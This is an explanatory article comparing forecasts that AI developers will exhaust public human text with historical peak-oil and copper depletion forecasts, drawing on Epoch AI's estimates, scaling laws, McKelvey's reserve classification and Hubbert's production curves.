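# Peak oil and other resource-exhaustion forecasts as analogies for training data

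## The comparison between oil and training text

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from text that people have written, such as web pages, books, news articles and forum posts. Developers have enlarged the datasets for their biggest models much faster than people write new text, and since 2022 researchers have tried to forecast when the datasets will be as large as the supply of written text. These forecasts are much like earlier ones about oil, metals and fertiliser. Some people use the comparison to argue that text, like oil, is finite and will run short, while others argue the opposite because forecasts of the end of oil have repeatedly failed.

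### Who makes the comparison

The best-known version of the comparison comes from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI. At the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in December 2024, Sutskever showed a slide that called data the fossil fuel of AI. He argued that computing power was still growing but data was not, "because we have but one internet" (Reuters, *AI with reasoning power will be less predictable, Ilya Sutskever says*, 2024). Low (2024), reposting a report from The Verge, quotes the line that people remember: "We've achieved peak data and there'll be no more." Computing's *Genuinely intelligent AI will be unpredictable, warns former OpenAI chief scientist* ends the quotation more strongly, with "now we've run out". The difference matters because peak oil is only the year of highest production, and a great deal of oil is extracted afterwards. According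 to The Verge, Sutskever also said that existing data could still take AI further.

Six months earlier, Tamay Besiroglu had likened the scramble for text to a "literal gold rush" that depletes a finite natural resource (O'Brien, 2024, *The AI gold rush is hitting a 'bottleneck'*, Associated Press). Besiroglu is one of the researchers behind the most widely cited forecast of text exhaustion, from the research institute Epoch AI. Selena Deckelmann of the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, told O'Brien it was "kind of amazing" to be having natural-resource conversations about things people write.

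In 2006 the British entrepreneur Clive Humby used the slogan "Data is the new oil" to make a point about data's value. The journalist Wendy Grossman applied the comparison to depletion soon after Epoch AI's first forecast appeared. *Lost for words* (Grossman, 2022) compared good prose to oil reserves and aquifers, stocks that took ages to build up and refill just as slowly. Grossman also matched the forecasters' three remedies to the energy industry's: accepting lower-quality text was like fracking, finding new kinds of data like turning to renewables, and improving algorithms like energy efficiency.

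In *Is AI About to Run Out of Data?*, an essay for TIME, the historian Niall Ferguson and the writer John-Clark Levin (2024) draw the opposite conclusion from the same history. They note that some oil gushes from shallow holes, while other oil sits in shale and takes elaborate work to extract. Before the 1973 embargo, when oil was cheap, producers bothered only with the easy kind. When prices soared, they went after the rest. Ferguson and Levin argue that data varies in the same way, and that developers have so far taken what was free and tidy and are running out of only the cheap data.

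In *A Stargate for Data* (July 2026), AI researcher Will Depue takes a position between the camps. Depue calls the internet a "one-time civilizational subsidy" to AI, because people spent decades writing it for other purposes and developers got it for free. Depue thinks the subsidy is nearly spent, and that developers will have to pay heavily for the far larger amount of useful data in companies, archives and people's heads.

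### How models use text

Before training, software splits text into tokens, the units a model processes. A token is a word or part of a word, and averages about 0.8 of an English word. The model is a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. The exhaustion forecasts concern pre-training, the stage in which the model repeatedly predicts the next token of a text. After each batch of predictions, the training procedure adjusts the parameters to make the correct tokens more likely. Researchers measure the prediction error as a quantity called loss, and models with lower loss are generally more capable.

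Loss falls in a regular way as models and datasets grow. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, write the standard relationship, which researchers fitted in 2022, as

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens in the training text, which the model reads once. E is the error that scaling cannot remove, and the other letters are constants fitted to experiments. The formula explains why bigger training runs have needed more text. If a developer keeps adding parameters without enlarging the dataset, the middle term shrinks towards zero but the last term stays the same, so loss approaches a minimum that depends on the size of the dataset.

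Compute-optimal training means choosing the model size and dataset size that give the best result for a fixed amount of computation. The 2022 rule puts the balance at roughly 20 tokens per parameter. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022), an Epoch AI forecast revised in 2024, uses the rule to project dataset sizes. Training takes about 6 arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about C = 6ND operations. Setting D = 20N gives D = √(20C/6), so the optimal dataset grows with the square root of computation, and four times the computation calls for twice the text. O'Brien cites actual growth rates from the 2024 revision of about 4 times a year for computation and 2.5 times for text, so developers have been adding text somewhat faster than the rule alone would require.

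One reason to use more text is overtraining, which means training a smaller model on more than 20 tokens per parameter. Reaching a given ability this way takes more computation in training, but the smaller model takes less each time someone uses it. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that Meta overtrained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 by a factor of nearly 100 and the 70-billion-parameter version by a factor of about 10. For a fixed amount of computation, overtraining by a factor of 5 raises the demand for text by a factor of √5, or about 2.2.

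A developer short of text can train on the same text more than once, and each full pass is called an epoch. Press accounts sometimes confuse this with overtraining. O'Brien's, for example, describes researchers who "overtrain" on the same sources several times. Niklas Muennighoff, a researcher who tested repetition, told Nicola Jones of Nature in December 2024 that a model learned as much from four passes through a dataset as from the same quantity of fresh text, but that the benefit dropped off quickly after that. Qin and colleagues trained models of 14 million to 600 million parameters and extrapolated to larger ones. They estimate that four epochs is right only for a model of about 3 billion parameters with about the compute-optimal amount of text, and that the recommended number falls as models and datasets grow.

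Repeated text and synthetic data are two substitutes for new human writing. Synthetic data is text that a model produces, either from scratch or by rewording human text.

### The two arguments

Ferguson and Levin argue mainly from oil. Set out in general form, so that it covers the other resources too, the optimists' argument has four steps:

1. Past forecasts that a resource would run out mostly failed.
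2. They failed because reserves grew as prices rose and technology improved, because substitutes appeared, and because demand changed.
3. The same forces act on text.
4. So forecasts that text will run out will probably fail too.

Ferguson and Levin cite "peak oil" as evidence for the record of failure, referring to the idea, made famous by the geologist M. King Hubbert, that world oil production would reach a maximum and then decline. They write that new extraction methods have proved generations of such predictions wrong.

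Ferguson and Levin spend most of their essay arguing that the same forces act on data. In their analogy, a high oil price corresponds to the money to be made from models that can draft contracts or write software, and shale corresponds to the data that developers have not yet used. They cite estimates that between 96% and 99.8% of online data is beyond the reach of search engines, and that institutions such as the Smithsonian and the UK National Archives have yet to digitise around 90% of their collections. They also include information that nobody records, such as the movements of a surgeon's hands. They call these sources "proven reserves", the oil industry's term for deposits that companies have located and can extract profitably at current prices. Companies that clean and label data, such as Scale AI and Labelbox, correspond to refineries, and synthetic data corresponds to alternative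 energy. On the demand side, Ferguson and Levin expect that models that reason better will need far less data to learn.

One could also ignore why past forecasts failed and argue that, since most were wrong, the forecast for training text probably is too. This argument depends heavily on which past forecasts one counts. An argument based on the causes of those failures depends on whether text responds to price, technology and substitution as oil did.

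The pessimists' argument is closer to arithmetic:

1. The stock of public human text is finite.
2. People add to it slowly.
3. The datasets for the largest training runs grow exponentially.
4. So within years a single run will use as much text as the whole usable stock, and finding more text will postpone that date only briefly.

Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the supply of text grows by between 0% and 10% a year. Direct measurements of the web conflict, so they rely on indirect evidence, such as the number of internet users, which rises by only 2–4% a year, and the number of tweets per user, which has stayed roughly constant. Hiring writers would not change much either. Grossman wondered in 2022 whether developers might pay struggling professional writers to produce text for the models, and the 2024 revision of the Villalobos paper includes a relevant calculation. Ten million people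 typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year. That is a useful amount, on the scale of the text in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages used to build many datasets, but the wages would come to hundreds of billions of dollars.

The same researchers fitted a trend to about 80 language models from 2010 to 2024 and estimated that datasets grew by a factor of 2.4 a year, with a plausible range of roughly 1.9 to 3. At that rate, extra supply adds little time. Doubling the stock would delay its exhaustion by less than ten months, and a tenfold increase would delay it by a little over two and a half years. Pablo Villalobos, the forecast's lead author, rounded the latter figure to "around three years of scaling" for Nature.

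The two sides define the stock differently. The pessimists mean a quantity of public text that they can estimate now and project forward. Ferguson and Levin mean a supply that grows as developers become willing to pay more, and that includes much material that is neither public nor text.

### Three claims that the comparison runs together

"AI is running out of data" can mean that the stock of human text is finite, that developers will have used it up by a particular date, or that progress in AI will then stop. The second claim also requires estimates of the stock's size and how quickly developers are using it, and the third also requires evidence that nothing else can replace fresh human text.

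Training on text does not destroy it, so the date also needs a definition. Villalobos and colleagues define it as the year when a single training run would use a dataset as large as the effective stock, their estimate of usable public human text, adjusted for quality and repetition. They put the stock at about 300 trillion tokens and expect developers to reach it between 2026 and 2032.

| | Is the stock finite? | When is it used up? | Does progress then stop? |
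|---|---|---|---|
| Sutskever | Yes, there is one internet | "Peak data" already in 2024 | No, but pre-training in its present form ends |
| Besiroglu | Yes | 2026–2032 | It may slow |
| Villalobos and colleagues | Yes, for public human text | 2026–2032, most likely around 2028 | Probably not |
| Ferguson and Levin | Cheap data is; the rest is vastly larger | Cheap data soon | Not for lack of data |
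| Depue | Public text is | Soon, no year given | No, but its speed depends on collecting data |

Sutskever remained sure that training data was finite but became vaguer about when it would run out. In Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever* (2025), recorded about a year after the NeurIPS talk, he called the data "very clearly finite" but said only that pre-training would run out of it "at some point". He did not predict a halt in AI progress on either occasion. He ended the NeurIPS talk by discussing superintelligent machines, which he thought were obviously coming, and he listed data generated by models among the ways forward. In the interview he described a return to an "age of research", in which developers look for new training methods instead of scaling up the existing one. Elon Musk has made the boldest claim about the date, that AI developers have already exhausted all human data for training.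 OpenMined's *No, AI hasn’t run out of data* quotes Musk's claim and disputes it.

These speakers rarely, if ever, predict outright that progress will stop. Besiroglu comes nearest. He told O'Brien that developers who hit the limit "can't really scale up" their models "efficiently anymore", and that scaling had probably been the most important source of improvement. The paper he co-wrote is more hopeful, concluding that synthetic data, learning from other kinds of data and more efficient training will probably get developers past the bottleneck. It also cites a 2023 estimate by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, of a 10% chance that scaling could stagnate for lack of data. Data Stewards' *AI Summer, Data Winter*, a response to the discussion of "peak data" in the AI Index Report 2026, goes further, warning that growth in AI capability may be nearing a "structural ceiling".

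Ferguson and Levin dispute this last kind of prediction, which they attribute to sceptics who think AI progress is about to stop. They are closer to Sutskever on the fate of freely available text than their headline, "The History of Oil Says No", suggests. They write that the sceptics are right about cheap data. Depue, writing two years later, expects developers to replace it much as Ferguson and Levin described, by paying for data that used to be too expensive to collect.

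## Reserves, resources and the stock of text

Ferguson and Levin call undigitised archives and other untapped data "proven reserves". Mining geologists use that term only for deposits that are profitable to extract, and most of this data is not yet profitable to extract. People who disagree about how much text is left often mean different quantities, and geologists have had separate names for these quantities since the 1970s.

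### McKelvey's classification

Vincent McKelvey, then director of the US Geological Survey, proposed the scheme in a 1972 article in *American Scientist*. The Bureau of Land Management's *Classification of Mineral Reserves and Resources* recommended the article to professionals in minerals and other fields. The scheme ranks each deposit by how certain geologists are that it exists and how profitable it would be to extract. On the usual diagram, certainty increases towards the left and profitability towards the top, so reserves are in the top left corner.

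The official definitions come from the U.S. Bureau of Mines and U.S. Geological Survey's *Principles of a Resource/Reserve Classification for Minerals* (1980). A resource is a concentration of material that people can extract economically now or might be able to one day, including deposits that geologists only suspect exist. A reserve is the part of the known resource that "could be economically extracted or produced at the time of determination".

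Each scale has finer steps. A deposit is measured if geologists have sampled it at close intervals, and indicated if they have sampled it at wider ones. It is inferred if they assume that the mineral continues beyond where they sampled. Undiscovered resources are hypothetical if geologists expect them in a known mining district, and speculative if they would lie in new districts or be of an unfamiliar type. On the economic scale, a deposit is economic, marginal or subeconomic. Material too poor to be worth extracting even in future is classed as "other occurrences" and does not count as a resource.

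Oil analysts add another quantity, the ultimately recoverable resource, which is all the oil that producers have extracted plus all they ever will. *Global Oil Depletion* (Sorrell, Speirs and colleagues, 2009), a review for the UK Energy Research Centre, concluded that this quantity depends on economics and technique as much as on geology. Estimates for conventional oil ranged from 2,000 to 4,300 billion barrels. The world had produced 1,128 billion by 2007, or about 26% to 56% of the total, depending on the estimate.

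### How price sets the size of a reserve

The clearest illustration comes from American copper in the early 1970s. Pratt and Brobst (1974), in *Mineral Resources*, reported official estimates of US copper reserves at three prices:

| Price per pound | US copper reserves (million short tons) |
|---|---|
| $0.50 | 83 |
| $0.75 | 114 |
| $2.00 | 180 |

The copper in the ground is the same in every row, but a higher price makes it worth digging deeper and processing poorer rock. With copper selling at 65 to 70 cents, 100–110 million tons counted as reserves under the strict definition, and the other 70–80 million counted as subeconomic. Companies also had reasons to report less than they knew about, since they competed with one another and some states taxed minerals in the ground.

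Pratt and Brobst did not think price alone would turn the rest into reserves. They warned that this would take enormous research efforts with long lead times, and that crash programmes in response to a shortage would not be enough.

### The "years left" calculation

A common way to forecast exhaustion is to divide reserves by annual production. In 1970 world copper reserves were about 280 million metric tons, enough for 47 years at that year's rate of mining, so the calculation implied that copper would run out in 2017. Because production kept growing, miners had extracted that much by around 2000. The U.S. Geological Survey puts the total mined since 1970 at about 712 million tons, but reserves in 2024 were 980 million, three and a half times the 1970 figure.

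The ratio has no clear downward trend. The figures below up to 2017 are from the International Copper Association's *The Long-Term Availability of Copper* (2018), an industry publication that uses Geological Survey data. The last figure is the reserves listed in Flanagan's *Copper* (2026) divided by estimated 2025 production of 23 million tons.

| Year | 1950 | 1960 | 1970 | 1975 | 1980 | 1990 | 2000 | 2017 | 2025 |
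|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Years left" | 38 | 39 | 47 | 61 | 49 | 35 | 26 | 40 | 43 |

This is because reserves are what the U.S. Geological Survey calls a "working inventory". Proving that a deposit is worth mining requires expensive drilling, and a company that already has decades of ore has little reason to pay for more of it. The ratio therefore reflects how far ahead mining companies plan. It would stay roughly level for a long time whether the Earth's crust held ten times the present reserves or a thousand times, so it is also no evidence that copper is inexhaustible, though copper producers often cite it. The International Copper Study Group's *Long Term Availability of Copper* calls it "highly improbable" that copper will run out, citing an average of 38 years of reserves since 1960.

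Estimates of the whole resource are a better guide to what remains, but they change too. In 1970 geologists estimated that the world's known and undiscovered deposits held 1.6 billion tons of copper. In the latest assessment, which Flanagan cites, the estimates for 2015 are 1.5 billion tons in known deposits and another 3.5 billion in undiscovered ones.

### How Epoch AI estimated the stock of text

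Epoch AI's 2024 forecast starts from a raw count of text and then adjusts it for usefulness. Villalobos and colleagues began with the indexed web, meaning the pages search engines list, and used Google's index to represent it. They estimated the size of the index from the frequency of words. If a word appears on one in a thousand pages of a large sample of the web, and Google reports 250 million results for it, the index holds about 250 billion pages. Across 100 words ranging from common to rare, the median estimate was 250 billion pages, with a 95% interval of 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. Part of the uncertainty comes from Google's own figures, because its ordinary search page reports only about half as many results for a given word as the programming interface the researchers used.

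They then converted pages to tokens:

tokens = pages × bytes of text per page × tokens per byte

An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token is about 4 bytes. Combining the central values gives roughly 440 trillion tokens. The researchers instead ran simulations that drew each quantity from its range of plausible values, and got a median of 510 trillion tokens with a 95% interval of 130 to 2,100 trillion. The Common Crawl archive has about 130 trillion tokens.

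For the whole web, including pages that search engines cannot reach, they based their estimate on the number of internet users instead of the number of pages. From the user statistics of large platforms, they estimated that people uploaded between 180 and 500 trillion tokens in 2024. They scaled this figure to the number of internet users in other years, assuming that the average user writes the same amount each year, and added up the years. The total was 3,100 trillion tokens, which they treat as an upper bound on the indexed web.

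The amount of text on closed platforms is harder to estimate. The researchers estimated how much people had written on each of four platforms, then divided each estimate by the platform's share of web traffic to get a total for all such sites. Facebook, with about 100 trillion tokens and 3.6% of traffic, gives a total of 3,000 trillion. Reddit, a public site included as a check, gives 140 trillion. They averaged the four results to get 760 trillion, which they expect to be accurate only to within a factor of ten.

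For private messages, they multiplied the 100 billion messages a day that Meta's apps handled in 2020 by an average length of 4.5 tokens, and concluded that the stock is over 1,000 trillion tokens. The average length should be about 7 tokens, because the average WhatsApp message in their source had 5.66 words and a token is about 0.8 words. Correcting this makes the stock about 1.6 times larger, which hardly matters given how rough the estimate is. Email could add some 625 trillion tokens a year, if a tenth of messages are unique and average 50 words.

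None of this private text goes into the headline figure. Villalobos and colleagues started from the indexed web and made two adjustments:

1. **Quality.** They judged that developers can use between 10% and 40% of web text, after removing duplicates, without making the model significantly worse. In one experiment they cite, the best results came from keeping only a tenth of the raw text, and adding the rest was no better than repeating that tenth.
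2. **Repetition.** To allow for several passes through the same text, the paper multiplies the stock by 3 to 5, while Epoch AI's online summary gives a factor of 2 to 5.

The result is an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion. The paper's graph shows about 400 trillion in 2028, which is consistent with growth of 7 or 8% a year from 300 trillion in 2024.

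The amount of distinct, usable text is much smaller than 300 trillion tokens. If a fifth of the 510 trillion tokens is good enough to use, which is around the middle of the quality range, that gives only about 100 trillion. The rest of the 300 trillion comes from training on the same text more than once. The figure includes books and scientific papers only if they appear on indexed web pages. It leaves out closed platforms, messages, email, paper archives and synthetic data. It also leaves out images and video, which were separately estimated to be equivalent to about 300 trillion and 1,350 trillion tokens of text, respectively.

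The forecast's range of dates, 2026 to 2032, is an 80% interval. Even a tenfold difference in the stock moves the date by only about two and a half years, so much of the spread comes from uncertainty about how quickly datasets will grow.

This method avoids one of the mistakes in the "years left" calculation because it lets both the stock and developers' use of it grow. But the effective stock still resembles a reserve more than a resource. The quality filter works like a copper mine's cutoff grade, the lowest concentration of metal worth processing, and better methods could change it. New findings about filtering and repetition have already changed the estimate once, from about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text in the 2022 version. The forecast's 0–10% annual growth accounts for people writing more, but not for another revision of that kind.

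Two months after the 2024 revision, Epoch AI published *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, which estimates that the equivalent of 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion tokens will be available for training by 2030. This appears to be the institute's latest related figure. The report puts the indexed web at about 500 trillion words, growing by half by 2030, and assumes that images, video and audio could triple the available data. Because the new estimate includes these other kinds of data, it does not replace the estimate of 300 trillion tokens of text.

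### Where each kind of text belongs

McKelvey's two scales apply fairly well to text. Certainty means how well people know that the text exists and how much there is, and profitability means whether its value for training exceeds the cost of getting it.

| Kind of text | How well do people know it? | Is it worth using now? | Place in the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good pages in Common Crawl | Anyone can download and count them | Yes | Reserve |
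| Good pages elsewhere in Google's index | Estimated from samples | Yes | Inferred reserve |
| Pages that fail quality filters | As for good pages | No | Subeconomic resource |
| Paywalled and licensed text | Owners know what they have | Depends on the owner's price | Reserve, marginal or subeconomic |
| Undigitised archives | Catalogued, but not in tokens | Mostly not, because of the cost of scanning | Mostly subeconomic |
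| Private messages | Total known to within about a factor of ten | Doubtful, and legally risky | Restricted resource |
| Knowledge never written down | Nobody has measured it | Only in small amounts | Outside the grid |

Even the public web falls into more than one category. Common Crawl's pages are like a thoroughly sampled deposit. Villalobos and colleagues assume that the indexed pages outside Common Crawl are like those inside it, which is the same assumption geologists make about an inferred deposit.

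Paywalled text is a reserve for a developer that can buy a licence for less than the text is worth in training. If the two sides are still negotiating, "marginal" describes it better. The U.S. Bureau of Mines and U.S. Geological Survey include in that category deposits where a company is already acquiring land or building a mine because it reasonably expects better prices or lower costs.

Archives are the clearest case where Ferguson and Levin's term "proven reserves" is wrong. The Smithsonian's unscanned collections certainly exist, but under the 1980 rules a known deposit is not a reserve unless someone can currently produce it at a profit. An archive would move up the grid if scanning became cheaper or developers became willing to pay more for text. Ferguson and Levin expect both, and their argument would be just as strong if they called the archives a resource.

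Knowledge that nobody has written down fits the scheme worst. Miners extract copper that is already in the ground, but someone has to write this text before a model can be trained on it, which is closer to manufacturing than to mining. Villalobos and colleagues think that paying people to write could still be worthwhile on a small scale for certain types of data. Local circumstances sometimes make it profitable to mine a little ore from a deposit too poor to count as a reserve, and the 1980 rules include a warning against using such cases to reclassify similar deposits elsewhere. By the same reasoning, a developer that pays a few thousand experts to write out what they know has not shown that all human know-how is a reserve.

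### Blocked pages

Website owners have increasingly asked AI developers not to run crawlers, the programs that copy web pages, on their sites. The 1980 scheme has a category for "restricted" reserves, which meet every requirement for a reserve except that laws or regulations forbid extraction. An owner's request is not a law, and whether the law supports it depends on the country and on how courts apply copyright and contract law to training.

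A blocked page can therefore fall into different categories. If the owner blocks crawlers to charge for access and a developer is willing to pay, the page is still a reserve, but at a higher cost. If the owner refuses to sell and the law supports the refusal, the page is a restricted reserve. If the law does not support the refusal, the page still counts as a reserve, though a developer might leave it alone to avoid a lawsuit or bad publicity. Blocking does not affect copies that an archive made earlier.

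Epoch AI's figure doesn't reflect any of these distinctions. It is based on Google's index, so text from a newspaper that admits Google's search crawler but blocks AI developers still counts towards the 300 trillion tokens, and neither adjustment removes it. To that extent, the figure overstates how much text developers can freely collect. Geologists are supposed to record restricted quantities separately and give the reason for the restriction, and people estimating the stock of text could do the same in future.

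### Private messages

Under both official versions of McKelvey's scheme, private messages would be a resource even if the law forbade their use, and only the label would differ. In the 1974 version, a reserve had to be both legal and economic to extract, and anything that failed either test but might pass after a change in the law was an "identified-subeconomic" resource. The 1980 version removed legality from the definition, so a banned deposit stays in its economic category and is marked "restricted". The later version suits messages better because it separates whether they would be useful from whether anyone may use them.

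Messages are a weak candidate for useful training data. Villalobos and colleagues note that nobody has documented the quality of messages well, and they expect social media text to be substantially worse than ordinary web pages. Competing companies control the data, so no single training run is likely to include all of it. WhatsApp also encrypts messages end to end, so Meta cannot read them in transit. The researchers call using such data a grave violation of privacy that would probably face legal challenges.

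Villalobos and colleagues calculate that text from messages and closed platforms would delay the bottleneck by only about a year and a half, even if developers could use all of it and it were as good as the rest of the web. The raw stock could then reach 3,000 trillion tokens.

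## Hubbert's peak and the record of peak-oil forecasts

Hubbert (1956), in *Nuclear Energy and the Fossil Fuels*, likewise found that a much larger supply of oil would do little to postpone the peak in US production. He estimated that production would peak around 1965, or around 1970 if there were a third more oil. Production did peak in 1970, which made Hubbert famous. By 2008 it had fallen by about half, but then rose to new records, and people still disagree about whether his theory was right.

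### How Hubbert drew the curve

Hubbert, a geologist at Shell, presented the paper to a meeting of the American Petroleum Institute in San Antonio. US oil production had grown by 7.9% a year between 1880 and 1930, doubling every 8.7 years, and he pointed out that no finite resource could support such growth for long. The country produced 100 million barrels in 1903, and ten doublings would turn that into 100 billion barrels a year. Growth this fast also makes the past a poor guide to how long a supply will last. Americans took 80 years to extract the first half of the 53 billion barrels they had produced by the end of 1955, and 16 years to extract the rest.

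The forecast rests on two facts about any finite resource. Production starts at zero and must eventually return to zero, and the area under the full curve of yearly production equals the total amount ever produced, because barrels per year multiplied by years gives barrels. So a forecaster who has the production record and an estimate of the total can extend the curve by hand, bringing it back to zero so that the area under it matches the estimate.

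Hubbert based his total on an estimate by Lewis Weeks, a geologist at Standard Oil of New Jersey. Weeks had put the oil under US land at 110 billion barrels. Hubbert raised this to 130 billion, partly because extraction methods had improved, and added 20 billion for offshore fields, which made 150 billion. He also tried a total of 200 billion, which he said meant finding the equivalent of eight more East Texas oil fields. AAPG Explorer, a magazine for petroleum geologists, calls the extra 50 billion arbitrary.

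Each grid rectangle on Hubbert's graph represented 25 billion barrels, so a total of 150 billion filled six. Past production had already filled slightly more than two. Output was still rising, so the peak had to be higher than the current level. But it could not come much later, because the remaining area also had to include a long decline as old fields slowed down. Hubbert found it almost impossible to draw a curve that peaked far from 1965. Adding two rectangles, or 50 billion barrels, moved the peak to about 1970. He expected that better ways of getting oil out of existing fields would mostly slow the later decline and do little to postpone the peak.

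Hubbert's 1956 forecast for the United States depends on an estimated total of recoverable oil and does not use discovery rates. He used discovery data only later, as a separate way of estimating that total. Economics from the Top Down's *Peak Oil Never Went Away* (2020), a defence of Hubbert, instead traces the prediction to a steep fall in the rate at which companies were discovering American oil.

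### The logistic formula

The 1956 curves had no formula behind them. Hubbert adopted one in 1962, after a group at the US Geological Survey had challenged his estimate of the total, according to Bentley, Miller and colleagues (2009), in *Comparison of global oil supply forecasts*, a technical report for the UK Energy Research Centre (UKERC). The formula describes a logistic curve:

P = kQ(1 − Q/U)

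In the formula P = kQ(1 − Q/U), P is production per year, Q is cumulative production so far, and U is the ultimate total. The constant k is the rate at which Q would grow if the supply were unlimited. While Q is small, the bracket is close to 1 and production grows exponentially. As Q approaches U, the bracket shrinks to zero, and so does production. Under this formula, production peaks when Q is half of U, and the decline mirrors the growth.

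The time from any starting date to the peak is

T = ln(U/Q₀ − 1) / k

where Q₀ is cumulative production at the start and ln is the natural logarithm. Hubbert's figure for the end of 1955 gives Q₀ = 53 billion barrels. With k = 0.06, the results are:

| Assumed total, U (billion barrels) | Years to the peak | Peak year | Year Hubbert drew |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 10 | 1966 | 1965 |
| 200 | 17 | 1973 | 1970 |
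| 300 | 26 | 1981 | – |

In 1956, the US Department of the Interior considered an estimate of 300 billion barrels reasonable. That was double Hubbert's main estimate, but using it would have postponed the forecast peak by only about 16 years. The delay is short because the peak date depends on the logarithm of the total. While production is growing by several per cent a year, each additional billion barrels lasts for less time than the one before. The forecast for text is even less sensitive to the estimated total, because datasets grow much faster than oil production did.

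The choice of k matters too. With k = 0.06 and U = 150, the formula gives a maximum of 2.25 billion barrels a year, but the country had already produced 2.42 billion in 1955. Choosing k to match actual production in 1955 puts the peak in 1964 for U = 150 and 1972 for U = 200, so a third more oil still delays the peak by only eight years.

Forecasters can also use the formula to estimate U without relying on geologists. Dividing both sides by Q gives P/Q = k − (k/U)Q, which is a straight line. A forecaster can plot P/Q against Q for past years, extend the line to where P/Q reaches zero, and read off U. This works only if production follows a logistic curve. Bentley and colleagues say there is no reason it must, and that Hubbert never claimed it would. He said that real curves could be lopsided or have several peaks, which his followers and critics often forgot.

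### What happened to American oil

*M. King Hubbert and the rise and fall of peak oil theory* (Deming, 2023) gives US oil production in 1970 as 3.5 billion barrels. Hubbert's formula, assuming a total of 200 billion barrels, predicted the date of the peak correctly but put the maximum at only 3.0 billion. People tend to forget that his main estimate, which assumed a smaller total, put the peak five years too early. His reputation grew anyway, and in 1990 the US National Academy of Sciences called the theory a "mathematical proof".

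For a long time the decline also resembled Hubbert's curve. Output fell in every year but one from 1985 to 2008, according to the US Energy Information Administration (EIA, 2015). It ran slightly above the curve, mostly because of Alaska, which the 1956 estimate left out, and fields far offshore in the Gulf of Mexico, according to AAPG Explorer. By 2008 production had fallen to 1.8 billion barrels a year.

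Then companies combined horizontal drilling with hydraulic fracturing, which cracks rock by pumping in fluid at high pressure, and began producing large amounts of tight oil, the oil held in shale and other dense rock. US production averaged 10.96 million barrels a day in 2018 (EIA's *U.S. crude oil production grew 17% in 2018* (2019)), compared with 9.64 million in 1970 (NS Energy (2019)). EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026), published in October, lists 13.7 million barrels a day for 2025 and forecasts 13.9 million for 2026 and 14.3 million for 2027. No country had ever produced as much crude oil in a year as the United States did in 2025, according to EIA's *The United States produced more crude oil than any other country* (2026).

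Hubbert's estimates of total US production have also proved too low. Deming puts cumulative US production at 239 billion barrels by the end of 2021. The yearly figures in EIA's *U.S. Crude Oil Supply & Disposition* add nearly 14 billion for the next three years, bringing the total to about 253 billion by the end of 2024, and it grows by some 5 billion each year. In 1956 Hubbert gave 200 billion only as the total that would follow if his main estimate were 50 billion too low, but by 1967 he was insisting that the total would not exceed 200 billion.

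A bigger total would not have made the forecast accurate, however. The formula puts the peak in 2025 only if U is about 3,500 billion barrels, which implies production of over 50 billion barrels that year, ten times what the country actually produced. Hubbert underestimated the total, but he also wrongly assumed that production would rise and fall only once.

Some older oil regions were still declining in 2018, when US output passed its 1970 record. Output fell again in Alaska and fell for the fourth year in a row in California, and Oklahoma remained below its 1967 record. EIA attributes nearly 60% of that year's national increase to Texas, mainly the Permian region in the west of the state, and reports record output in New Mexico, Colorado and North Dakota.

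In the same paper, Hubbert forecast that American natural gas production would peak around 1970 at 14 trillion cubic feet a year. Oil & Gas Journal's *Flaws seen in resource models behind crisis forecasts for oil supply, price* argues that his method consistently understated how much oil and gas the country could produce.

### The second peak in Illinois

Hubbert had already seen a production curve of this shape. His 1956 paper includes the histories of two states to show that production in real oil regions starts and ends near zero. Ohio fitted this pattern well, with production rising sharply from 1884, peaking around 1896 and then slowly declining.

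Oil production in Illinois peaked twice, so a single curve did not fit it. Glacial deposits cover almost the whole state, so early prospectors had to rely on the few places where the underlying rock was visible. They began finding oil around 1905, made most of the discoveries they could this way within about five years, and then found nothing new for 25 years while output declined. In 1937 companies started exploring with the seismograph, which maps buried rock layers by recording the vibrations they reflect. Production peaked again in 1940, at about four times the first peak, according to Deming.

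A forecaster using Hubbert's method in Illinois in 1930 would have based the total on what surface geology could find and drawn a smooth decline to zero. The curve would have followed his rules about zero production and the area beneath it, but the area would have been far too small. Hubbert recognized this problem in Illinois, where he put the total at about 4 billion barrels, of which the state had produced less than half. He predicted a third cycle of discovery and production there because nobody had yet explored the deeper rocks, but he drew only one peak for the United States as a whole.

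He explained in 1982 that the irregularities of small areas tend to cancel out over a large one. This is sensible when each local boom has a local cause, because a surge in one state can offset a decline in another and keep the national curve smooth. But fracturing and horizontal drilling raised production in Texas, New Mexico, Colorado and North Dakota within the same few years, so the increases added up. National production followed the Illinois pattern of a long decline and then a second, higher peak.

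Ohio eventually did the same. In 2019 it produced more than 27 million barrels, which beat its record from the 1890s.

### Forecasts for the world

For the world, Hubbert used a total of 1,250 billion barrels. He assumed that production would peak at about two and a half times its 1956 level, which put the peak around 2000. He noted that the peak would come earlier if the maximum were higher and later if it were lower.

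Bentley and colleagues list about 30 world forecasts made between 1956 and 2005, including these:

| Forecast | Oil covered | Assumed total (billion barrels) | Forecast peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubbert, 1956 | Conventional | 1,250 | About 2000 |
| Hubbert, 1969 | Conventional | 1,350 or 2,100 | 1990 or 2000 |
| BP, 1979 | Probably conventional, outside communist countries | Not given | 1985 |
| Campbell and Laherrère, 1995 | Conventional | 1,800 | About 2005 |
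| Edwards, 1997 | Probably conventional | 2,836 | 2020 |
| International Energy Agency, 1998 | Conventional | 2,300 | 2014 |
| PFC Energy, 2004 | Conventional and non-conventional | Not given | 2018 |
| Deffeyes, 2005 | All oil | Not given | 2005 |

Hubbert's first world forecast was much too low. He expected production to peak at about 35 million barrels a day, but by 2007 the world was producing at least twice that. It had extracted 1,128 billion barrels by then, and at that pace would have passed his estimate of total recoverable oil within about five years. As forecasters raised their estimates of the total, they pushed back the expected peak, from around 2000 in forecasts made before 1990 to as late as 2020 in some later ones.

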